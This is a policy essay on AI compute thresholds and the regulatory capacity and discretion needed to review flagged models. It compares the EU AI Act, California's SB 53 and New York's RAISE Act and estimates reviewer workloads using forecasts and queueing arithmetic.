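# Reviewing AI Models Flagged by Compute Thresholds: The Capacity and Discretion Regulators Need

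## What a compute threshold decides and what it leaves to a regulator

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats an AI model differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one, requiring companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) carries "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

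Crossing a compute threshold brings a model to the attention of a public agency. Someone must then examine the model, judge how dangerous it is and decide what its developer has to do. This review takes skilled staff, access to the model, legal powers and time. The agencies that now do this work, or may soon have to, differ widely in how much of each they have.

### Training compute and why laws use it

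Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed.

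*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a sense of the scale. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips seldom run at full speed.

Developers can also estimate the figure before training starts, from quantities already in their plans. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. This early estimate is the first attraction for a legislator, since most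 other facts about a model, such as how many people use it, emerge only after release.

A regulator could also, in principle, check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, by comparing it with the chip-hours that the developer's cloud provider logs for billing. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

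There is also no agreed way to count compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run that produces the basic model. The AI Act's recitals also count later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, when fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. It matters more now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a separate kind of training, and the computation a model uses while it answers have both gained in relative importance.

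The third attraction of a compute threshold is that compute is linked to a model's ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls fairly predictably as training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. Training also costs more as compute rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and most small firms.

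### The case for a first filter

Compute is a crude proxy for risk, as its best-known defenders acknowledge. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each correlation were 0.8, for example, and compute were related to risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want it to serve only as an initial filter. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

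Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger light, provisional duties: notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing the risks. More burdensome and lasting requirements should wait for better evidence, chiefly from capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. They allow a few precautions at the threshold, such as protecting the model against theft, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

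Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons against relying on tests for dangerous abilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which models a law covers. A developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist, so it could not know in advance whether the law will apply. Scores change when a question is reworded slightly or when test questions have leaked into the training data. Evaluators have no standard set of tests, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the ones used. It is also far harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. These are good reasons not to use capability tests as the initial filter, but an agency that later runs the same tests on flagged models faces nearly all the same difficulties.

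### The objection that compute tracks risk poorly

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute determines neither a model's capability nor its risk. Cohere develops language models and so has an interest in where the threshold is set, but its argument can be judged on its merits. Cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs all raise performance without more compute. Risk depends on capability, but also on what the training data contained, what the developer did to make the model safer, and where people use it. A model that searches a historical archive poses quite different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' clinical notes.

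The second half of this is hard to dispute. For the first half, Cohere relies partly on cases in which small models beat large ones, such as Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforming Falcon 180B (180 billion). These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model may train on far more data, so parameter count doesn't measure training compute, and because the models compared are not all of the same age. They show that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve, but not that compute is a poor guide to which of a given year's models are the most capable. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, maintains that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

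Other evidence for the objection is stronger. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using much more compute on each answer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided among those who support well-executed thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who accept them only in combination with measures that track risk more closely.

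The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds without calling them accurate, and Cohere, which criticizes them, stops short of calling them worthless. They disagree about how much is lost when a law starts from a poor proxy, and about whether anything better is available as early and at a similar cost.

### Thirty flagged models, three of them dangerous

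Suppose the objection is right, and a regulator faces 30 models that cross a threshold, 3 of which are dangerous.

With only 3 dangerous models among the 30 above the threshold, requiring strict safeguards for all of them would burden 27 harmless models, while letting all of them through would release the 3 dangerous ones. Someone therefore has to review the models to determine which are dangerous. If compute tracked risk closely, perhaps 27 of the 30 would be dangerous, and the legislature could require strict safeguards for every model above the threshold with few applied unnecessarily and little left for an agency to judge. The less closely compute tracks risk, the more regulation has to rely on the review to identify the dangerous models.

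The objection also implies that some dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose 400 models do, and 2 of them are dangerous. The legislature could lower the threshold until it catches both, but that might flag 150 models instead of 30, requiring five times as many reviews to catch two more dangerous models. It could instead let the agency designate individual models below the threshold, as the AI Act does, but the agency would then have to monitor all 400 for signs of trouble. Or it could drop compute altogether, which, as Transformer points out, would mean running capability tests on every new model, all 430 in this example. Cohere's own proposal, to single out the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks, would require someone to choose those benchmarks, run them and keep them current. Cohere's paper also warns that regulators could be overwhelmed if too many models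 need close scrutiny.

One way to accept the objection and avoid the extra work is to stop reviewing models and regulate only their uses, for example in hospitals or in hiring. Heim and Koessler agree that much of the regulation of bias and discrimination should target uses. But regulating uses does little about a model that helps a criminal plan an attack, because the criminal is not operating in a regulated setting.

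Reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose the agency's tests correctly identify 90% of dangerous models but wrongly judge 10% of harmless ones dangerous. On average, the agency will catch 2.7 of the 3 dangerous models and wrongly judge 2.7 of the 27 harmless ones dangerous, so about half of its adverse findings will be wrong. If the errors are independent, there is also a 27% chance that at least one dangerous model passes review. The agency will therefore often act against the wrong developer if it relies on a single test result, but waiting for certainty may allow a dangerous model to be released.

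The threshold puts 30 names on a list. It leaves these judgements to someone else:

- which models to examine first, and how closely;
- whether a model can really do the dangerous thing, including after a user has fine-tuned it or connected it to other software;
- how far to trust the developer's own tests;
- how likely the ability is to end in harm, given who would want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself;
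- whether the developer's safeguards are good enough and, if they are not, what to require;
- whether a developer that claims its model is harmless has made its case;
- when an updated version needs a new review;
- whether some model below the line belongs on the list, and whether the line itself should move.

### The agencies that make these judgements

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It is the only one of the three bodies here that works with legal powers over developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's availability and fine the company.

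The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives the acronym as CAISSI, which may reflect a change of name. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to compel their cooperation.

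The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too depends on developers' agreement, because no statute gives it power over a model.

### Capacity and discretion

Capacity is what an agency needs to carry out a review: staff, money, computing resources, access to the model, and the legal powers to obtain information. Discretion is the range of choices the statute leaves to the agency about whom to review, how, and with what result. Debates about AI regulation often confuse the two, although an agency can have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

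A regime that is strict in law can still leave decisions to developers if the regulator lacks staff who can check their reports. For example, a statute might let an agency review any of the 30 models by any method, and clear, restrict or ban each one. If the agency employs only two officials, and neither can run an evaluation, they can read what the developers send but cannot check it. They must then either accept 30 favourable reports or restrict a model on a guess and face a court challenge from its developer.

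Suppose instead that an agency has a hundred good engineers but no power to act. It finds the 3 dangerous models and tells their developers, but it can't stop a developer from releasing its model anyway. A larger budget would solve the problem for the agency with two officials, but it would only improve this agency's reports unless the legislature also gave it the power to act.

CAISI is closer to the second case than to the first. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can test the models' underlying abilities. That is better access than many regulators with formal powers could expect. But developers grant it voluntarily, and CAISI describes one purpose of its agreements with them as "driving voluntary product improvements".

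Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) noted at the time that the centre still lacked permanent legal standing. A bill to write it into law advanced through a House Science panel the following month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress could make the centre permanent without giving it any say over a model's release. Until it has that say, its influence depends on whether developers, officials and the public hear its findings and believe them. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the government's small AI testing unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

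## Dividing the work between the statute and the agency

A legislature that adopts a compute threshold must also decide how much to leave to an agency. It can write developers' duties into the statute, so that they apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, or it can let an agency decide, model by model, which developers have which duties. Most laws do some of each. The balance depends on whether duties apply automatically, who has to prove that a model is dangerous or harmless, who can change the threshold, and where the criteria for risk are written.

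One way to compare the options is to ask which duties would still bind a developer if the agency never acted. The agency might not act because it lacks staff, its political superiors object, or it is busy with other models.

### Self-executing duties

A self-executing duty binds the developer without any decision by the agency. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, consists mostly of such duties. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the signed text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model must publish a short report on it by the day of release. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer counts as a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes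 how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

These duties have little fixed content, however. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A large developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so those that make few commitments have little to comply with.

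The EU's duties go beyond disclosure. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are also self-executing, so the agency doesn't have to make a decision before they apply. But a developer can't tell from a word like "adequate" how much is enough, and someone has to settle that for each model. Because the duties are so broad, the agency faces a harder decision when it enforces them than the one it avoided at the start.

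A legal duty can also take effect before anyone has the power to enforce it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU's duties for new general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later. In the meantime, it received information from developers and discussed compliance with them. Developers' behavior during that year is weak evidence of how they would behave without a regulator, because they knew when the office would gain those powers.

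Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, so a passive Attorney General would leave most of the Act unenforced. The whistleblower protections are an exception. An employee responsible for managing these risks can sue if her employer punishes her for reporting a serious danger or a breach, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins.

### Case-by-case designation

Under designation, a developer takes on extra duties only when the agency names its model. The AI Act combines designation with duties that apply without an agency decision. Under *Article 51*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, a model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission may make that decision on its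 own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for that decision: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, test results, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. The annex gives no formula for combining these, so the Commission has to weigh them.

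Suppose a developer finds a more efficient training method and uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to build a model as capable as the best ones trained with 10²⁶. The model falls below the EU's threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. In principle its capabilities could still bring it under Article 51 without a designation, but someone would have to measure them first, and the developer has little reason to volunteer. Otherwise the Commission would have to learn of the model, gather evidence, apply Annex XIII and defend its decision. Under the Act, the Commission "may" designate a model but doesn't have to. If it did nothing, the developer would probably operate without any of the duties in Article 55.

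Designation also invites litigation. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expect developers to contest the designation of models below the threshold, possibly up to the EU's Court of Justice. Zalando and Amazon similarly challenged the Commission's decisions to classify them as very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. Novelli and colleagues accept that developers need a way to correct mistakes, but warn that rich companies can use it to delay the stricter rules.

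California and New York have no designation procedure, so a dangerous model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay outside both states' laws until their legislatures changed them. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. The European Commission's *Article 52* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) puts it on the developer of any model above the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the arguments fall short, the Commission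 rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

In the earlier example of 30 flagged models, the evidence on 10 might remain inconclusive. Those 10 would escape the stricter duties if the agency had to prove danger, but would remain subject to them if developers had to prove harmlessness. An agency that must prove danger also has more work, because it has to investigate all 30 models before any duty applies. Under Article 52, the Commission has to examine only the cases that developers contest, perhaps 5 of the 30.

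Those five still require officials who can tell a good technical argument from a bad one. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not say what happens to the developer's duties in the meantime. The better reading is that they continue while the developer waits, since Article 51 ties the classification to the model's capabilities and nothing in Article 52 suspends it.

For a model below the threshold, the burden is instead on the Commission to justify a designation. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new and detailed reasons.

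SB 53 has no exemption for harmless models, so the state does not have to review flagged models to decide which are harmless. Some developers will therefore publish risk documents about models that pose no serious risk. But the law mainly requires disclosure, which is consistent with Heim and Koessler's advice that crossing the threshold should trigger only light duties.

### Who may change the threshold and the criteria

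A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, it misses efficient models. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which is a factor of 16 over three years. A developer could then match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Second, it catches more and more ordinary models. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, if the most advanced model in the world were exactly at the threshold, the leading model two years later would use 16 to 25 times as much compute.

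The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, according to its questions and answers on general-purpose models. This is a binding rule that amends or supplements minor parts of a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each block it. California gives nobody in the executive branch this power. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

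Criteria for risk can stand in several places, and the choice affects how quickly they can change and how firmly they bind:

- **In the statute.** SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Courts can apply this directly, but changing it takes a new law.
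- **In delegated rules.** The Commission can rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. This is quicker than legislation and still binding.
- **In guidance.** Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes how the Commission's guidelines explain the ways to contest the presumption. The Commission can revise guidelines most easily of all, but a court need not follow them.
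- **In the developer's own documents.** This is where SB 53 leaves the capability levels that count as dangerous.

If the agency never acted, the statutory criteria and Annex XIII as first enacted would continue to apply. Developers would have no guidance and would have to interpret the law themselves.

### One model under three laws

A hypothetical developer with annual revenues of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's. It releases the model in 2027 in the EU, California and New York.

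Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending text, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act.

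| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the model automatically? | Yes, through a presumption | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer show that the model is harmless and leave the regime? | Yes, but it bears the burden of proof | No | No |
| What binds the developer if the agency never acts? | Notifying the Commission; evaluating the model; assessing and mitigating risks; reporting serious incidents; cybersecurity | Publishing and following a framework; a report at release; regular summaries of risks from internal use; reporting incidents within 15 days; no misleading statements | As in California, but reporting incidents within 72 hours |
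| What depends on the agency? | Rulings on contested cases; designating models below the threshold; judging whether safeguards suffice | A channel for incident reports; advice on new definitions | A channel for incident reports; the form and fee for a disclosure statement; any additional reporting rules |
| Who can change the threshold? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature | The legislature |
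| Who can seek penalties? | The Commission | The Attorney General, against large developers only | The Attorney General, against large developers only; the new office, over disclosure statements |

California's and New York's laws share definitions but differ in who can change a developer's reporting schedule. Both require large developers to send a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's new office must agree to any other schedule, so the three-month schedule stands if the office never replies.

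The disclosure statement is harder to classify because the requirement reads like a self-executing ban, but developers can't fully comply without agency action. New York forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement about its identity and owners and paid its share of the office's costs. The office prescribes the statement's form, and the department calculates each developer's share. If neither did so, a court would be unlikely to punish developers for failing to comply fully.

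The developer could instead be a start-up with $200 million in revenue. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, the final training run would cost about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could raise from investors. The EU's duties would stay the same. In California and New York, the start-up would still have to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it would need no framework, and neither state's Act sets a penalty if it fails to comply. A self-executing duty without a penalty is still legally binding, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to comply. New York's original definition of a large developer was based on compute, but the amendment based it on revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

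### How California dropped its Frontier Model Division

California had earlier considered a specialised agency. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the June draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) proposed a Frontier Model Division. Developers would have certified their compliance to the division every year. It would have reviewed the certificates, published summaries of its findings, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. From 2027 it would also have set the amount of compute that brought a model under the law.

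Amendments in August 2024 removed the division. Wiener presented this as a simplification, since the Attorney General would have enforced the law in any case. The California Legislature's final text gave the existing Government Operations Agency the power to update the threshold, with a new Board of Frontier Models to approve its rules. Developers would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General. The state therefore kept the rule-making but gave up routine review, since no specialist body would have read each developer's certificate and published its findings.

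Newsom vetoed the bill that September. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, records his point that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

SB 53 reduced the state's role further. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of this power among several changes "to address opposition concerns". Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced it. The same changes dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. In a little over a year, California had gone from a proposed agency that would set the threshold itself to a department that may only suggest a new one. The veto had called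 for regulation to keep pace, but the final law can do so only if the legislature keeps amending it.

### When legislatures delegate

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare a legislature's decision to delegate to a firm's choice between making a part and buying it. Legislators can work out detailed policy in their committees, but this takes time and risks mistakes on subjects they understand poorly. They can instead rely on an agency's expertise, at the risk that it will pursue aims they dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran examined major American laws from the decades after the Second World War and found that Congress gave agencies more discretion on complex technical subjects, and less when the opposing party held the presidency.

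John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) adds that legislators need the time and skill to write detailed laws. Huber and Shipan compared statutes on the same subject and treated longer ones as leaving less discretion. Legislatures wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to write them, and shorter ones when they had other means of correcting an agency. Huber and Nolan McCarty argued in 2004 that a weak agency also discourages delegation. Its officials may fail to carry out instructions even when they try, so legislators gain less by threatening to punish disobedience.

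Legislators in the EU, California and New York faced similar uncertainty about AI, so if uncertainty alone determined how much they delegated, all three would have delegated a great deal. The EU did so by giving the Commission power over the threshold, the criteria and individual designations, while Parliament and the Council kept a veto over changes to the rules. California delegated very little, and uncertainty can't explain the difference.

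Distrust explains California's limited delegation only if the theory is stretched to include distrust from outside government. Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature, so a theory based on conflict between parties predicts generous delegation. The committee's analysis points instead to outside opposition, including from two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Legislators may have been accommodating companies' distrust of a future regulator to get the bill passed.

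Low capacity is a better explanation for California, which had no agency with experience of frontier models. But New York had none either, and its legislature created an office, authorised it to make rules and charged large developers for its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In response, the state added detail to the statute and gave an agency more power. Low capacity seems to discourage delegation only where legislators don't expect to build capacity. Three laws that differ in so many other ways can't settle the matter, but they are evidence against any single-factor explanation.

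These laws also expose a gap in the theory, which describes a choice between legislature and agency, whereas SB 53 leaves much of the substance to the companies it regulates. Nothing in the signed bill fixes how safe a model must be, and many of its almost 7,000 words concern whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Because of that length, it might still look like a law that leaves little open by Huber and Shipan's measure. *The European Union's AI Act* similarly argues that many of the EU Act's central provisions hand critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight.

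### Detailed statutes or broad mandates

The argument for a detailed statute is that it needs few officials. SB 53's threshold would apply to the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model even if California employed nobody who understood machine learning. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework on its website, and a journalist or a competitor can compare it with what the company does. The weakness is that updating the law requires legislators' time and votes, while figures in Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a threshold can drift by a factor of 16 within three years.

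Supporters of a broad mandate reply that an agency can act between legislative sessions by lowering a threshold, adding a criterion or designating one troublesome model. But these changes take staff time, and the AI Office's workload is growing. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments made the office solely responsible for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. The officials who might designate a model below the threshold may be busy with these systems instead.

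Self-executing duties cope fairly well when a threshold catches too many models, because each additional developer publishes its documents at modest cost and with little work for the state. But they don't apply to a dangerous model that the threshold misses. Agency discretion is therefore most useful below the threshold, where no fixed rule can identify the few dangerous models in advance. Above the threshold, a legislature loses little by writing the basic duties into the statute, and doing so protects those duties if the agency fails.

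The AI Act comes closest to this division. If the AI Office did nothing, developers of models above the threshold would still owe the duties in Article 55. The main loss would be that no models below the threshold would be designated. The Act relies more on the office for the content of those duties, because only a competent reviewer can tell whether a developer has mitigated a risk or only claimed to. In New York, by contrast, the office may require developers to report and publish more, but the state's Act gives it no express power to cover a model below 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

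## Estimating how many models must be reviewed and how many reviewers that takes

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the number of models that cross the threshold each year and how long one review takes. Researchers have forecast the number of models in some detail, but much less is public about review time, which affects the estimate just as strongly.

### Models already above the threshold

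Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from the largest developers, the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and then estimated the training compute of each.

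Most of the estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 as high-precision and calls another 10 speculative. Where a developer has published too little about its training, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. An agency that receives notifications has better figures for the models they cover, but it still needs estimates like these to identify developers that failed to notify it.

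Some models fall very close to the threshold. A later table from Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the true figure is just over 3% higher, the model exceeds the EU's threshold. It scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 and was trained with an estimated almost seven times as much compute.

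### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They expect the world's total computation for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and assign 30–40% of it to training models for release. They divide that share among large and small models in the proportions that held between 2017 and 2023, and count the models above each threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times with varied assumptions to produce a range of counts.

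Their totals are cumulative, but an agency's workload depends on how many models arrive in a year. The table therefore also shows the increase in the median total from each year to the next, as a rough estimate of new arrivals.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end, median (90% range) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
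| New that year | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end, median (90% range) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New that year | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

The method's ranges contain the actual totals for 2020 to 2023. This is only modest support, because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from those same years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. It projects more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are close but not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which includes any model that meets at least one test, such as having over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million.

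Nearly every model at the frontier passes one of those tests, but smaller ones often don't. When Epoch AI published its forecast, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP a thousand times below the frontier. The forecasts for that threshold in the later years are therefore probably too low.

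Developers may keep some models out of the EU, which would reduce the AI Office's share. The share also depends on whether video generators count as general-purpose models, which Kumar and Manning were unsure about. The European Commission's guidelines have since included text-to-video models above 10²³ FLOP, which would cover three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

A legislature could keep the number steadier by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of that run, with little change from 2025 to 2028. A steady caseload suits an agency with a fixed budget. But a model would escape review once a competitor trained a much larger one, even if the smaller model were as dangerous as before.

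### Updates, modified versions and internal models

Epoch AI's forecast covers training runs, and developers release new versions much more often than they train a model from scratch. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 by the following April, not counting smaller and "Pro" versions. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimates for the later versions, so an outsider can't tell how many involved a new large training run. An agency might count these releases as one model or six, depending on the rule for updates.

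Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that everything the original developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, both before and after release. This reduces the number of notifications, but it saves less work than it seems to, because a review of one version may be a poor guide to what another can do.

If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, it becomes the provider of a new model. For an original trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $2.3 million at the 2024 rental prices Heim and Koessler used. Most companies that adapt a model for their own customers would use far less. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk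 model must meet all the duties for such models, including notification.

Neither forecast includes models that developers never reveal. These could be the most advanced models, if a developer uses them in its own research before releasing anything. Officials in California and New York may still learn of some from large developers' regular summaries of internal risks.

### From arrivals to workload

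The calculation needs four quantities:

- the arrival rate (λ), the number of models that come in for review each year;
- the review time (T), the number of weeks one team spends on one model;
- the number of teams (n), each of which reviews one model at a time;
- utilisation (ρ), the arrival rate divided by the number of reviews the agency can complete in a year.

If a team works 48 weeks a year, yearly capacity is n × 48 ÷ T, and ρ = λ ÷ capacity.

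Suppose an agency has 40 technical staff in 8 teams of 5, and a review takes 12 weeks. These figures are illustrative, and no agency has published them. Each team completes 4 reviews a year, so the agency completes 32. If 24 models arrive in a year, utilisation is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. If 40 arrive, utilisation is 125% and the backlog grows by 8 models a year. After three years, 24 models are waiting, which would take the whole agency nine months to review.

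These two arrival rates are close to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2027, which imply 23 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 40 above 10²⁵. The same 40 people could therefore keep up with reviews under California's or New York's threshold but would fall steadily behind under the EU's.

By Little's law for queues, if an agency keeps up with its work, its average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time from arrival to decision (L = λW). With 24 arrivals a year and 12 weeks each (a quarter of the working year), the agency has 24 × 0.25 = 6 models under review on average, which occupy 6 of its 8 teams.

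Outsiders can also use Little's law to check how fast an agency works. If it receives 24 models a year and has 18 open cases on average, each case takes an average of 18 ÷ 24 of a 48-week working year, or 36 weeks. If the agency claims to finish each review in 12 weeks, models must be waiting in a queue for the other 24.

Queues form well before utilisation reaches 100%, because models arrive at uneven intervals. Epoch AI's table shows six developers, including Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and DeepSeek, releasing models between 16 and 24 April 2026. The six may not all have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but if they had, an agency with two free teams would have left four waiting.

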